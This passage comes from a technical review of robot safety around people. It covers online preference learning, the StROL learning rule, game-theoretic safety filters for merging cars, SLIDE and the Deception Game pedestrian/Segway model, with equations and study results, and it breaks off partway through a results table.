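The expected $D$ is 0.97. A step ahead has a $D$ that is 2.97 lower, so the estimate falls by 0.297. Even a sideways step lowers the estimate, because the robot's model predicted that the person would retreat.

If the person keeps walking ahead and the scores stay the same, the estimate goes from 0.60 to 0.38, 0.21 and 0.08. The changes get smaller because the robot gives each step ahead a higher probability than the last. If the person behaves as the model describes, the two terms in the bracket are equal on average at the true weight, so the estimate tends to stay near it. A single action can still move the estimate further from the true weight. For example, if the true weight is 0.5, a step ahead that takes the estimate from 0.60 to 0.38 increases the error from 0.10 to 0.12.

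### Which weights the robot can learn

The forward computation starts from one position and one estimate and collects every joint state that some sequence of human actions can produce:

$$\mathcal R_0=\{(x_H^0,w^0)\},\qquad \mathcal R_{k+1}=\{f(z,u_H): z\in\mathcal R_k,\ u_H\in\mathcal U\}.$$

A weight is learnable within $k$ observations if it occurs in any of the sets up to $\mathcal R_k$, regardless of the person's position by then. In the example, the weights learnable from 0.9 in one observation are 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00. Bajcsy and colleagues repeated the computation for a range of starting estimates and recorded when each weight first became learnable. The robot observed the person 29 times, once every 0.2469 s over 7.16 s.

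Starting from $w = 0.9$, the robot needed about 4.7 s (19 observations) to learn that the person was mainly goal-driven ($w = 0.1$). Starting from $w = 0.25$, it could reach any other weight in under 2.2 s (at most eight observations).

The distance each robot's estimate has to move explains little of this gap, since it is 0.8 for the first robot and up to 0.75 for the second. In the chair example, four observations are enough to move the estimate either from 0.9 to below 0.1 or from 0.25 to above 0.9.

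The layout of the bookstore explains the rest. Obstacles block the person's direct path, so even someone who cares only about the goal must first walk away from the obstacles to get around them. Suppose a person behind a shelf can either stand still or walk out around its end, which gains 0.2 m towards the goal and 1 m of clearance. Walking out is better for any $w$. With the same learning rate, it raises the estimate from 0.9 to 0.92, although the person may be purely goal-driven. A robot that initially assumes people are obstacle-averse therefore receives little evidence against this assumption until the person has passed the shelves. A robot that starts at 0.25 is already close to the goal-driven weights, and many movements in the room would raise its estimate.

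Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a high initial $w$ is a poor choice here. The forward computation gives only best-case times, so it does not answer the question they raise in their introduction of which initial estimate would guarantee learning in a finite number of observations. The result also covers only one starting position of the person, and the times in seconds depend on α. A higher α would shorten them and make the estimate change more after each ambiguous step.

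### Changing the rule itself

A good starting point doesn't help if the learning rule misreads people. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, short for Stabilized and Robust Online Learning, redesigned the rule. In their main example, a robot arm carries a cup across a table, and a person pushes the arm to keep it away from a pitcher. The robot estimates a vector $\hat\theta$ of preference weights and updates it with

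$$\hat\theta^{+} = \hat\theta + \alpha\,d, \qquad d = \nabla_\theta\big(R(x_{\text{pushed}},\hat\theta)-R(x_{\text{unpushed}},\hat\theta)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $x_{\text{pushed}}$ is the next state with the person's push and $x_{\text{unpushed}}$ is the next state without it. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the pitcher, $d$ is just the change in the features that the push caused. A push that is too hard therefore changes the weights too much, and the person has to push back. The arm can end up alternating between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it.

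Mehta and colleagues treat the person's true preferences $\theta^*$ as an equilibrium of the learning dynamics, a point at which the estimate should come to rest. To test whether the estimate approaches it, they use a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Theirs is the squared error. With $e=\theta^*-\hat\theta$, it falls in one update if

$$\|e-\alpha d\|^2-\|e\|^2 \;=\; \alpha^2\|d\|^2-2\alpha\,(e\cdot d)\;<\;0 .$$

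The term $e\cdot d$ is positive when the update points towards the true preferences, and $\alpha^2\|d\|^2$ penalizes large steps. With a single weight, the error shrinks only if the estimate moves in the right direction by less than twice the error. The step from 0.60 to 0.38 in the chair example fails because it moves the estimate by 0.23 when the error is 0.10. A smaller α would fix an overshoot like this one but not an update in the wrong direction.

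The human actions that satisfy the condition form what Mehta and colleagues call the basin of attraction, a term control engineers usually use for starting states. One such action only brings the estimate closer to $\theta^*$, so the paper's claim that any such action makes the estimate converge to $\theta^*$ is too strong. Even if every action satisfies the condition, the estimate can stop short of $\theta^*$. For example, if the error falls from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.625, and each further improvement is half the last, the error never drops below 0.5.

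For a weighted sum of features, $d$ does not depend on the estimate, so under the original rule a further push moves even a perfect estimate away from $\theta^*$. The estimate stays at $\theta^*$ only if the person stops pushing once the robot gets the task right.

### Training the correction

StROL adds a correction $c$ to the original update, giving $\hat\theta^{+}=\hat\theta+\alpha(d+c)$. A five-layer neural network computes $c$ from the state, the human's and robot's actions, and the current estimate. The designer supplies a prior over preferences and a model of how people push. For each sample, the training program draws a true preference from the prior, finds the push that would best teach it, and adds random noise. It then adjusts the network to minimize the sum of the left side of the Lyapunov condition over all samples.

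That left side is the squared error after the update minus the squared error before it, so training minimises the average squared error after one step. The best possible network would move the estimate to the average of the preferences that could have led to the observed push, weighted by their probability in the training data, which makes the prior very influential. In a laptop example, a person wants the arm either to ignore the laptop or to avoid passing over it. The original rule gives gradual and inconsistent results for similar pushes, whereas the trained rule sorts pushes into two broad regions, one for each preference.

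Mehta and colleagues keep $c$ no larger than $d$, so the correction can cancel or turn an update but cannot reverse it. They do not verify that the trained network satisfies the condition for pushes outside the training data, so StROL has no proof of convergence for a real user.

### Simulations and a study with twelve people

The simulations compared StROL with four other rules. The first, Gradient, is the original rule. The second, called One, changes only the weight that best fits each push. The third, MOF (named after misspecified objective functions), ignores pushes that no known preference explains. The fourth, e2e, replaces the original rule entirely with a trained network.

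In the highway task, the robot car drove ahead of 250 simulated human drivers, one at a time, and estimated their driving preferences. In the arm task, 100 simulated people corrected a robot for five time steps to teach it which of two objects to approach and which to avoid. The arm task measured regret, the reward lost compared with the ideal path. Training assumed noise of 10% of the largest action on the highway and 25% for the arm, with no consistent bias. VT-Collab's *StROL RAL*, the project's code repository, gives these averages:

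| Task and simulated people | Gradient | One | MOF | e2e | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway error, as in training | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Highway error, 50% noise and 50% bias | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Arm regret, as in training | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 3.69 | 0.001 |
| Arm regret, 50% noise and 50% bias | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 3.25 | 0.16 |
| Arm regret, preferences not from the prior | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.12 | 0.12 |

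StROL was clearly better than the other learning rules when people behaved as in training. Heavy noise and bias removed this advantage on the highway but not with the arm. When preferences in the arm task did not come from the prior, StROL was not significantly better than Gradient, One or MOF. The same was true on the highway with an unexpected prior. (The repository lists StROL's error there as 0.10, probably a misprint for about 1.0.) In a further arm simulation, the designers trained StROL with a uniform prior but gave it the person's typical bias, and it still had the lowest regret. It also did better than the other rules when people switched to the other task after two of the five corrections.

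In the user study, 12 participants pushed a real Franka arm as it carried a cup across a table that held a plate and a pitcher. Each participant taught the arm three tasks with StROL, One and MOF, in varying order. The prior included the first two tasks but not the third, in which the arm had to keep away from everything.

| Average over all tasks | One | MOF | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.90 | 2.42 | 1.03 |
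| Time spent correcting | 2.50 s | 2.22 s | 1.38 s |

Both differences were statistically significant, and participants also rated StROL as the better and more intuitive learner. Regret is the more reliable measure because some participants gave up on One or MOF after a few pushes, which was recorded as a short correction time. The study did not include the plain gradient rule. Before each task the robot demonstrated the ideal motion, so participants were teaching a preference they had just seen, which is probably easier than expressing their own.

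### A correct estimate and a safe motion

The Lyapunov condition includes the robot's error about the person's preferences but not the distance between the arm and the pitcher, so the error can fall with every push and the arm can still hit the pitcher before the estimate is good enough. In the user study, VT-Collab observed a delay of about 2 to 4 s between a push and the updated estimate. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel 0.5 to 1 m in that time.

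Convergence does not guarantee safety on the highway either. A car that knows exactly how the driver behind wants to overtake still needs a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, and Mehta and colleagues measured only the estimate's error there, not the number of collisions. Convergence is also not necessary for safety, because a robot that guards against every possible weight can be safe without learning anything.

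A designer could prove safety while the robot learns by computing the backward reachable tube for the arm and its estimate of the person's preferences together. But seven joint angles and four preference weights already make eleven dimensions, too many to compute the tube on a grid.

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) makes a similar distinction for neural networks that learn inside a control loop. The best parameters change with the state of the system, so the learner cannot converge to fixed values. Physical stability requires a baseline controller that keeps the system stable when the parameters are frozen at any value, and learning slow enough not to destabilize it. Slower learning creates another problem for a robot near people, because the robot acts on a wrong model for longer.

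### Pushes that mislead and pushes that never come

StROL models people as always trying to teach, if somewhat inaccurately. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested assumptions of this kind with 60 participants, who each supervised a robot arm through 64 pick-and-place trials. People who supervised an incompetent robot tended to withhold corrections that it needed, and those with a highly competent robot were more prone to correct it unnecessarily. In StROL, no push means $d=0$, and the bound on the correction $c$ then makes it zero too, so when a person withholds a correction, the wrong estimate stays unchanged.

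*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) also uses the robot's motion before a push. One version of the method assumes that the person saw the robot's behaviour get steadily worse until they intervened, and another assumes that they saw it improve first and then get worse. In 876 corrections from 120 people, the motion before the intervention was most useful for predicting when people would correct the robot, while the correction itself was most useful for inferring the goal. The method learns from comparisons without assuming that the corrected motion is ideal, but it has no convergence guarantee.

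Even a well-meant push can be ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge and lengthens its path. If two preferences would lead to the same push and the current estimate lies midway between them, no update can satisfy the Lyapunov condition for both, because moving towards one means moving away from the other. Ngui and colleagues let people move the objects instead while the robot repeats the same motion. In their test with a cup beside the laptop, none of the models learned from robot motions alone that the laptop mattered. One model learned this when the laptop was moved, though the researchers generated all the examples themselves.

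*Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a changing goal in a continuous space, together with unknown parameters of the observed system. It uses only a recent window of observations so that an old goal stops affecting the estimate. A longer window filters out more noise, but a shorter one lets the estimate follow a new goal sooner. The local convergence result requires the initial estimate to be close enough to the truth and the parameters to affect the observations in sufficiently independent ways. This result comes from an earlier method for fixed parameters, and the support for changing goals is experimental. Zhou and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation and on a quadrotor, whose motion matches the solution to an optimal control problem far more closely than a person's does.

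## Merging with drivers who react to the robot

Most of the models so far assume that people walk or drive as if the robot were not there. Drivers at a busy roundabout, however, often slow down to let another car in. A safety filter that ignores this will override a robot car's planner whenever the car tries to enter, which can stop it altogether. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) lets the filter rely on a driver's cooperation for as long as the driver behaves as a game-theoretic model predicts. The paper is also the basis for the fourth chapter of Bajcsy's dissertation.

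### Leader or follower

The model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader picks the course that will turn out best once a follower has adapted to it. At the roundabout, a driver who leads keeps going and expects the robot to give way, while one who follows takes the robot's plan as given and makes room.

Let $\mathbf u_H$ be the driver's actions over the next two seconds and $\mathbf u_R$ the robot's plan. A reward $R_H$ scores how well the outcome suits the driver. It combines speed, comfort, lane keeping, progress and distance from the other car, with weights learned from recorded driving. Both roles use the noisily rational model:

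$$P(\mathbf u_H\mid x,\mathbf u_R;\text{follow},\beta)\propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\mathbf u_H,\mathbf u_R)},$$

$$P(\mathbf u_H\mid x;\text{lead},\beta)\propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\mathbf u_H,\mathbf u_R^*(x,\mathbf u_H))}.$$

In the second formula, $\mathbf u_R^*(x,\mathbf u_H)$ is the robot's best response to whatever the driver does. The robot cannot score infinitely many trajectories, so at each step it generates a finite set of plausible ones.

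The hypothesis $\theta$ is the driver's role. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer $\theta$ jointly with the model confidence β from the motion of both cars over the past two seconds. There are two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20), so the belief consists of six probabilities.

In a simplified example, the robot plans to enter, and the driver can either brake or drive on. Braking scores 1 whether the driver is a leader or a follower. Driving on scores 2 for a leader, who expects the robot to give way, and −2 for a follower, who expects a near-collision. The robot starts by assigning equal probabilities to the two roles.

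| | Follower, β = 0.1 | Follower, β = 1 | Follower, β = 20 | Leader, β = 0.1 | Leader, β = 1 | Leader, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking | 57% | 95% | 100% | 48% | 27% | 0% |
| Belief after the driver brakes | 18% | 29% | 31% | 15% | 8% | 0% |
| Belief after the driver brakes, then drives on | 33% | 6% | 0% | 34% | 27% | 0% |

When the driver brakes, the robot's belief that the driver is a follower rises from 50% to 77%. If the driver then drives on, neither role explains both actions well, so the robot's belief in β = 0.1 rises from 32% to 67%.

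### A tube that shrinks and reverts

To build the safety filter, the robot averages the six predictions, weighted by its belief, and drops every trajectory whose probability is at or below the likelihood threshold δ, here 0.001. The lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate at any moment in the remaining trajectories set the limits of the admissible action set $\tilde{\mathcal U}_H$. If one remaining trajectory brakes at 3 m/s² and another accelerates at 1 m/s², the set includes both actions and everything in between at every moment.

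The Isaacs equation from the first section changes in only one term, where the person's minimum is now taken over this set:

$$\max_{u_R}\min_{u_H\in\tilde{\mathcal U}_H}\nabla_x V\cdot f(x,u_R,u_H).$$

The state has five variables: the relative position (two numbers), the relative heading and the two speeds. Tian and colleagues compute tubes for different action limits in advance, and the robot looks up the matching one after each belief update.

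An example on a straight road shows how much the restriction can shrink the tube. The robot car has just pulled in at 6 m/s ahead of a driver doing 10 m/s, and it can accelerate at 2 m/s². If the driver can accelerate just as hard, the gap can close at 4 m/s for the whole two-second horizon, so the full tube contains every gap up to 8 m. If the robot is confident that the driver will brake at 2 m/s² or more, the gap closes by at most 2 m, so the restricted tube contains only gaps up to 2 m.

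When no role fits, the belief moves to low values of β, the predictions spread out and the tube grows again. How far it grows depends on δ. Bajcsy notes that δ should be smaller than one divided by the number of candidate trajectories, because otherwise even a uniform distribution would exclude them all. This condition is necessary for the full tube to return, but not sufficient. With 100 candidates and β = 0.1, a trajectory's probability still falls below δ if its reward is more than about 23 points below a typical one. Trajectories that steer into the robot are the most likely to stay excluded, because the reward penalises collisions. For the full tube to return, the candidates must also include the car's hardest possible braking, acceleration and steering.

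### Simulated drivers at a roundabout and on a highway

Tian and colleagues tested the filter on three kinds of simulated driver. The first played the Stackelberg game rationally, with a randomly assigned role, and the second played it with errors. The third ignored the robot and held constant controls, as a distracted driver might. The robot's planner always assumed that the driver would follow, so it was wrong about every leader, and the filter had to correct any unsafe actions that resulted.

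The table gives averages over 20 interactions per row. An override is a time step in which the filter took control from the planner.

| Scene and driver | Overrides, full tube | Overrides, adaptive tube | Gain in the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, rational | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.8% |
| Roundabout, with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.3% |
| Roundabout, distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway, rational | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.3% |
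| Highway, with errors | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.8% |
| Highway, distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

(The paper defines overrides as a number of time steps but describes the drop from 23.3 to 4.7 as about 20% fewer activations, so the figures may be percentages. Either way, the relative reduction is 80%.)

Neither filter allowed a collision. The adaptive tube avoided many interventions with drivers who played the game and almost none with the distracted driver, as it should. But twenty interactions are too few to establish a low collision rate. A filter that failed in 14% of interactions would have about a 5% chance of completing 20 without a collision.

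Two further tests at the roundabout each removed one part of the model. Without β, the robot inferred only the role and treated the game model as fully reliable. It collided with the distracted driver in 25% of interactions because the driver's actions fell outside the restricted limits, and it overrode its planner only 11.3 times, compared with 41.7 for the full method. The other test kept β but modelled the driver as indifferent to the robot. There were no collisions, but a cooperative driver never fitted this model, so confidence stayed low and the filter intervened 24.7 times, slightly more often than with the full tube.

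The confidence check is therefore essential to the method, at least with this driver. But a driver with constant controls is a fairly easy case, because they ignore the robot from the start. A driver who cooperates until the robot has committed itself is harder to guard against, because a long run of predictable behaviour slows the correction, as it did for the quadcopter. Tian and colleagues' update does not give less weight to older evidence, so if the driver in the braking example brakes for ten observations and then drives on, the robot still gives them a 93% chance of braking next.

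### Replaying recorded traffic

The evaluation includes real drivers only as recordings. Tian and colleagues replayed 200 encounters between two cars from INTERACTION, a public dataset of traffic recordings. They labelled one car in each pair as the robot and computed the tubes at every step. For comparison, they computed a tube from the lowest and highest controls that the other driver used in the following two seconds. A robot could not know these controls in advance, but they give the smallest tube that this way of setting limits could justify.

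The adaptive tube was much closer in area to this smallest tube than the full tube was, and it flagged fewer encounters as unsafe. The results appear only as plots, without numbers in the text. Real drivers regularly entered states that even the smallest tube classified as unsafe. Tian and colleagues attribute this to how they set the limits and to the assumption that the other driver will use any permitted action to cause a collision.

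These recordings are good evidence that the full tube would interfere with ordinary driving, but much weaker evidence about safety. Tian and colleagues argue that the adaptive tube preserves safety because it was larger on average than the smallest justified tube. But a tube with a larger area does not necessarily contain the smaller one, and the adaptive tube could still have been too small at some moments. A more direct test would count how often the driver's behavior over the next two seconds went outside the restricted limits.

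The replayed drivers also cannot react to the robot. Each recorded driver was responding to another human driver, and makes the same movements in the replay even if the filter makes the robot brake. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) conclude that replayed drivers cannot be used to meaningfully assess how a controller interacts. Simulated drivers do react, but Scarì and colleagues point out that common models of them, including reward optimisation, misrepresent human driving. Tian and colleagues' first two kinds of driver are reward optimisers, and the robot uses the same type of model to predict them.

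### A learned bound on the other arm

Writing down a reward is hard when two people reach across a table for the same mug. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) replaces the hand-written game with a neural network. The network takes in the last second of both arms' motion, the objects' positions and types, and the robot's plan for the next two seconds. It outputs a set of possible behaviours, called modes, for the person over the next second, each with a probability. Because the robot's plan is an input, the network can learn that the person tends to pick a mug when the robot goes for a bottle.

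The method, called SLIDE, treats each mode as a hypothesis $\theta$. For each one it collects the trajectories with a likelihood of at least δ and takes the lowest and highest joint torques, which gives a set $\mathcal U_H(\mathbf u_R;\theta)$. The person's admissible action set is the union over all modes to which the robot gives enough probability:

$$\mathcal U_H(\mathbf u_R)=\bigcup_{\theta:\,b(\theta)\ge b_{\min}}\mathcal U_H(\mathbf u_R;\theta).$$

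The guarantee rests on the inference hypothesis that the person's next action always lies in this set. The robot has to reach an object as well as avoid the person, so the value function combines two measures. With $\ell$ negative at an object and $g$ positive in a collision, it satisfies

$$V(z)=\max\Big\{g(z),\ \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \min_{u_R}\max_{u_H\in\,\mathcal U_H(\mathbf u_R)}V(z^+)\big\}\Big\}.$$

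The robot can reach an object safely from any joint state $z$ with $V(z)\le 0$. Because $z$ includes the predicted modes and their probabilities, SLIDE, unlike the roundabout filter, can account for how the robot's belief will change.

The joint state has 39 dimensions, 15 of them for the belief, which is far too many to compute the value function on a grid. Pandya and colleagues therefore approximate it with reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot plays against a simulated adversary confined to the admissible set. Training took 61 hours on one graphics card, compared with five hours for an unconfined adversary.

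In the test task, two simulated arms reach for two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person wants a different type of object than the robot does, and changes goals if the robot seems to be going for the same type. The baselines were a plain controller, a hand-tuned safety rule called the Safe Set Algorithm, a robot that guards against every possible action, and a version of SLIDE whose predictor does not see the robot's plan. Each completed 1,000 trials.

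| Robot | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Safe Set Algorithm | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Guards against every action | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predictor without the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the version that did not see the plan. The difference in collisions, 19 against 15, could easily be due to chance. Even the robot that guarded against every action collided 14 times, which suggests that the learned value function was wrong in places or that some trials started in positions where no action was safe.

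Using the robot's plan as an input lets SLIDE narrow the admissible set of human torques, mainly when the person is not changing goal. On a scale where 20 covers every torque the person can apply, the average range is 8.1 with the plan and 12.5 without it. Around the moments when the person changes goal, the ranges are 12.8 and 13.7, so knowing the plan gives the robot little extra freedom to act at those times.

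Pandya and colleagues also tested SLIDE against people who did not fit its training data. With a person who never changed goal, the collision rate was 1.8%, so the range of predicted modes was wide enough to cover this behaviour. With a person who always went for the object the robot seemed to be going for, the rate rose to 3.8%. They did not report the other robots' results with this person. SLIDE has no equivalent of β, and they suggest switching to the fully cautious robot when its predictions get worse, much as the roundabout filter reverts to the full tube.

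### When the restriction fails

The filter may return to the full tube too late, as in the corridor example in the first section. Suppose the robot on the straight road pulls in 3 m ahead of the driver because its model predicts that they will brake, but the driver is looking at the radio and holds 10 m/s. Even if the robot accelerates as hard as it can, the two collide after one second. When the filter reverts to the full tube, the robot is already more than 5 m inside it and has no safe action left unless it can steer away.

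A robot outside the full tube does not need the driver's cooperation. Once it moves between the two tubes, its safety depends on the driver staying within the restricted action set until the robot leaves. A high belief on entry is therefore not enough if the driver can still change their mind. Tian and colleagues' tube does not account for this because it keeps the action limits fixed for the whole two seconds.

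Both methods derive the person's limits from the robot's plan, but the filter abandons that plan when it starts an emergency manoeuvre. A driver who brakes for an entering car may accelerate again if the car stops halfway. The roundabout filter computes its tube as if the driver will keep to the old limits whatever the robot does. SLIDE updates its predictions at every step, but during training it takes the robot's plan from a simple controller that heads for the nearest object, even when the learned policy is moving elsewhere. People also cannot see the plan and react instead to the robot's motion, which may take a while to make the plan clear.

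### Live drivers and repeated encounters

Tests with people have become more common, but most test planners rather than reachability filters. Scarì and colleagues list several studies with eight to 24 participants, often with only a few trials per person. One of these studies introduced an influential controller that accounts for a driver's expected response when planning. Scarì and colleagues had participants in a driving simulator merge with this controller and with other human drivers. They measured merging success, perceived safety, workload and the participants' opinion of the other car, and found differences in driver experience that performance measures alone would miss.

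People also learn from one encounter to the next. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who began as followers but started to lead once the robot had merged ahead of them in more than three of the last six encounters. A robot that did not expect this change had significantly more collisions over 100 encounters than one that planned for it. In another experiment, 11 participants each crossed a drone's path 25 times. A drone that always gave way at the same distance had to back up for longer than one that varied the distance unpredictably.

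*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a merging simulator with 30 participants, who each met three versions of a robot car 20 times. When the car behaved transparently and accommodated them, participants increasingly refused to let it in. They did not become less willing to let in a deliberately unpredictable version, but its median trust rating was 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the transparent one. A version that switched between the two styles was as effective as the unpredictable one and scored 3 for trust.

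A filter that reverts to the full tube may encourage similar behaviour. The robot gives way whenever a driver stops fitting the model, so commuters who meet the same robot every morning could learn that driving erratically lets them go first. This would not make the full tube unsafe, but it would remove the efficiency the game model was supposed to provide. It would also change the data a learned predictor depends on, which matters for the statistical certificates discussed later.

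Some drivers fail to react because they have not seen the robot. In *In View or Out of View?*, Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) warn that a robot which ignores a person's field of view may attribute their actions to the wrong intent. In the roundabout model, such a driver would look like a leader. But a leader knows where the robot is and avoids hitting it, while a driver who has not seen it may change lanes into it. Fu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer the field of view from the person's actions, then adjust the robot's behaviour accordingly. In their 12-participant study, drivers had fewer collisions with cars that deliberately stayed out of their view. The method gives no safety guarantee of its own and relies on the underlying controller to exclude unsafe actions.

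The largest of these live studies, *Safety with Agency* (2025), tested a safety filter with 83 participants in a racing simulator. That filter corrects the participant's own driving, so it does not have to predict another driver. A comparable test of the roundabout filter would put the participants in the other car and record how often they leave the restricted action set while the robot is between the two tubes. If 300 such merges produced no collision, the collision rate would probably be below 1%. Mun and colleagues recorded twice as many merges for each version of their robot.

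## A pedestrian or a Segway rider

The roundabout filter keeps the driver's action limits fixed during each analysis. In *Deception Game*, Hu and colleagues let the human's limits change with the robot's belief. In their main example, a self-driving car approaches a human crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider. The car can usually infer which from a few observations, but the human can delay this by moving in a way that fits both types.

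### Two types and their speed limits

Each type has its own admissible actions. A pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 m/s in either direction. A Segway rider can move across it at up to 8 m/s, but only in one direction, called "forward" here. Both can move along the road at up to 0.75 m/s.

The car updates its belief with Bayes' rule. The likelihood for each type is a bell curve centered on the middle of that type's range, which is 0 m/s for the pedestrian and 4 m/s forward for the rider. Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 2 m/s. Observing a forward speed of $s$ m/s then changes the log-odds of a Segway by

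$$\frac{s^2-(s-4)^2}{2\cdot 2^2} = s-2 .$$

As in SLIDE, the admissible action set $\mathcal U(z)$ combines the actions of all types whose probability reaches a belief threshold $b_{\min}$. Bansal and colleagues' likelihood threshold δ removes single improbable actions, whereas $b_{\min}$ removes every action that only an improbable type could take. With a threshold of 20% and an even starting belief, a single observation has these effects:

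| Observed forward speed | Belief in a Segway | Types the car guards against | Admissible forward speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 m/s (stepping back) | 5% | Pedestrian | −2 to 2 m/s |
| 0 m/s | 12% | Pedestrian | −2 to 2 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 27% | Both | −2 to 8 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 50% | Both | −2 to 8 m/s |
| 3 m/s | 73% | Both | −2 to 8 m/s |
| 4 m/s | 88% | Segway rider | 0 to 8 m/s |

Pedestrians in this model cannot move at 3 m/s, but after observing that speed, the car still guards against the possibility that the person is a pedestrian. The bell curves have no speed limits, and Hu and colleagues do not require the learning rule to use the limits from the safety analysis.

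### One round at the crossing

Suppose the human is 10 m from the car's lane. The car will cross the human's path in 3 s and can still stop before reaching that path if it brakes within the next second. In 3 s a pedestrian covers at most 6 m and a Segway rider up to 24 m, so the car could hit only a rider.

A car that always guards against both types has to brake by the end of that second, even if the human has not moved. A car that takes its own learning into account can use the second to find out more:

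- If the human stands still, the belief in a Segway drops to 12%. The car sets this type aside and drives on.
- If the human sets off at 8 m/s, the belief in a Segway rises to almost 100% and the car brakes.
- If the human crosses at 2 m/s, the belief stays at 50%. After one second the human is 8 m from the lane, which a rider could cover in one more second, so the car has to brake.

The third human is the deceiver in the paper's title. A pedestrian's maximum forward speed is 2 m/s, which is halfway between the centers of the two bell curves, so observing it doesn't favor either type. A rider can hold this speed indefinitely and still accelerate to 8 m/s later.

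The car may continue for the first second only because the computation has already found a safe response for each of the three cases. If the last chance to brake were now, the car would have to brake immediately, since it could not learn the human's type in time.

### The game over the joint state

The dynamics $F$ move the joint state $z=(x,b)$, which combines the physical state $x$ with the car's belief $b$, forward by one step. Let $g(x)$ be positive as long as the car has not hit the human or left the road, and $\ell(x)$ positive once the car has passed the crossing. (These signs are the opposite of those in SLIDE.) The belief-space Isaacs equation is

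$$V(z)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max\big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H\in\,\mathcal U(z)}V\big(F(z,u_R,u_H)\big)\big\}\Big\}.$$

Hu and colleagues also minimize over bounded disturbances to the motion and bounded measurement errors. Because of the outer minimum, later progress cannot make up for a collision. The maximum with $\ell$ ends the game once the car is past the crossing.

The belief appears in neither $g$ nor $\ell$, so a wrong belief is not itself a failure. It matters because it determines which actions the human may take next. The human can therefore use each action both to move closer to a collision and to influence which actions will be admissible later.

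Like SLIDE's, the guarantee depends on the inference hypothesis, which here means that the human's next action always fits at least one type that the car gives a probability of $b_{\min}$ or more. Hu and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that, if this holds, the car can start from any joint state with $V(z)\ge 0$ and get past the crossing without a failure by taking the action that attains the maximum. The proof applies ordinary reachability theory to the joint state.

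If the threshold $b_{\min}$ is 0, the car never rules out a type. The admissible set is then the same for every belief, so the belief drops out of the equation and the solution is the same as for a purely robust car that learns nothing. The inference hypothesis also becomes very weak, because it requires only that the human fits some type on the list, though a cyclist at 10 m/s would still violate it. The threshold must not exceed one divided by the number of types, because above that value a uniform belief would leave no admissible action. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing a value by testing the inference on a large dataset.

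### How a type returns

The car never rules out a type permanently. If a type's probability rises back to the threshold, its actions immediately become admissible again, and the game includes this possibility from the start. Suppose the human moves forward at 4 m/s, which lowers the probability of a pedestrian to 12%, and then slows to 1 m/s. The probability rises to 27%, and the car has to allow for the human turning back. If the car had permanently ruled out a pedestrian, it might already be passing close behind the human, on the assumption that a Segway does not reverse.

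In this example, the car cannot start considering a Segway again in the same way. Once it has set that possibility aside, the inference hypothesis allows the human to move forward at no more than 2 m/s, and no speed up to 2 m/s raises the car's belief in a Segway. Measurement errors aside, the car can consider a Segway again only if the human breaks the inference hypothesis.

This gap is serious because a Segway rider may wait at the kerb before crossing. Five observations of someone standing still lower the log-odds of a Segway from 0 to −10. If the human then rides off at 8 m/s, each observation adds 6, so the belief in a Segway is only 2% after one observation and reaches 88% after two. Until then, the car assumes a top speed of 2 m/s. The guarantee fails because standing still is an admissible action for a rider, but the bell curve gives it a low probability.

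A car can still recover from such a surprise. In one simulated run with several possible goals, Hu and colleagues gave the car a 92% belief that the human would not cross, and later had the human turn abruptly towards goals the car had set aside. The car updated its belief quickly enough to get past safely. In the same situation, a car that relied on the most likely hypothesis and a car that permanently dropped unlikely hypotheses both collided, and a robust car was still waiting after 10 s.

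### An exact test in five dimensions

To solve the equation on a grid, Hu and colleagues simplified the crossing to five dimensions. Three describe the car, one gives the human's position on a fixed line and one is the belief. They compared four policies, all computed at the same grid resolution:

- The most-likely-type policy assumes that the human is whichever type currently has the higher probability.
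- The contingency policy guards against every type above the threshold, but does not expect a discarded type to return.
- The robust policy guards against both types at all times.
- The Deception Game policy solves the belief-space equation with $b_{\min}=20\%$.

Each policy was tested on the same 1,000 random combinations of starting state, prior belief and true type. The humans followed the inference hypothesis in one series, while in the other they could also take actions from types to which the car assigned a probability as low as 5%.

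| Policy | Failures, assumption holds | Average time | Failures, assumption broken | Average time |
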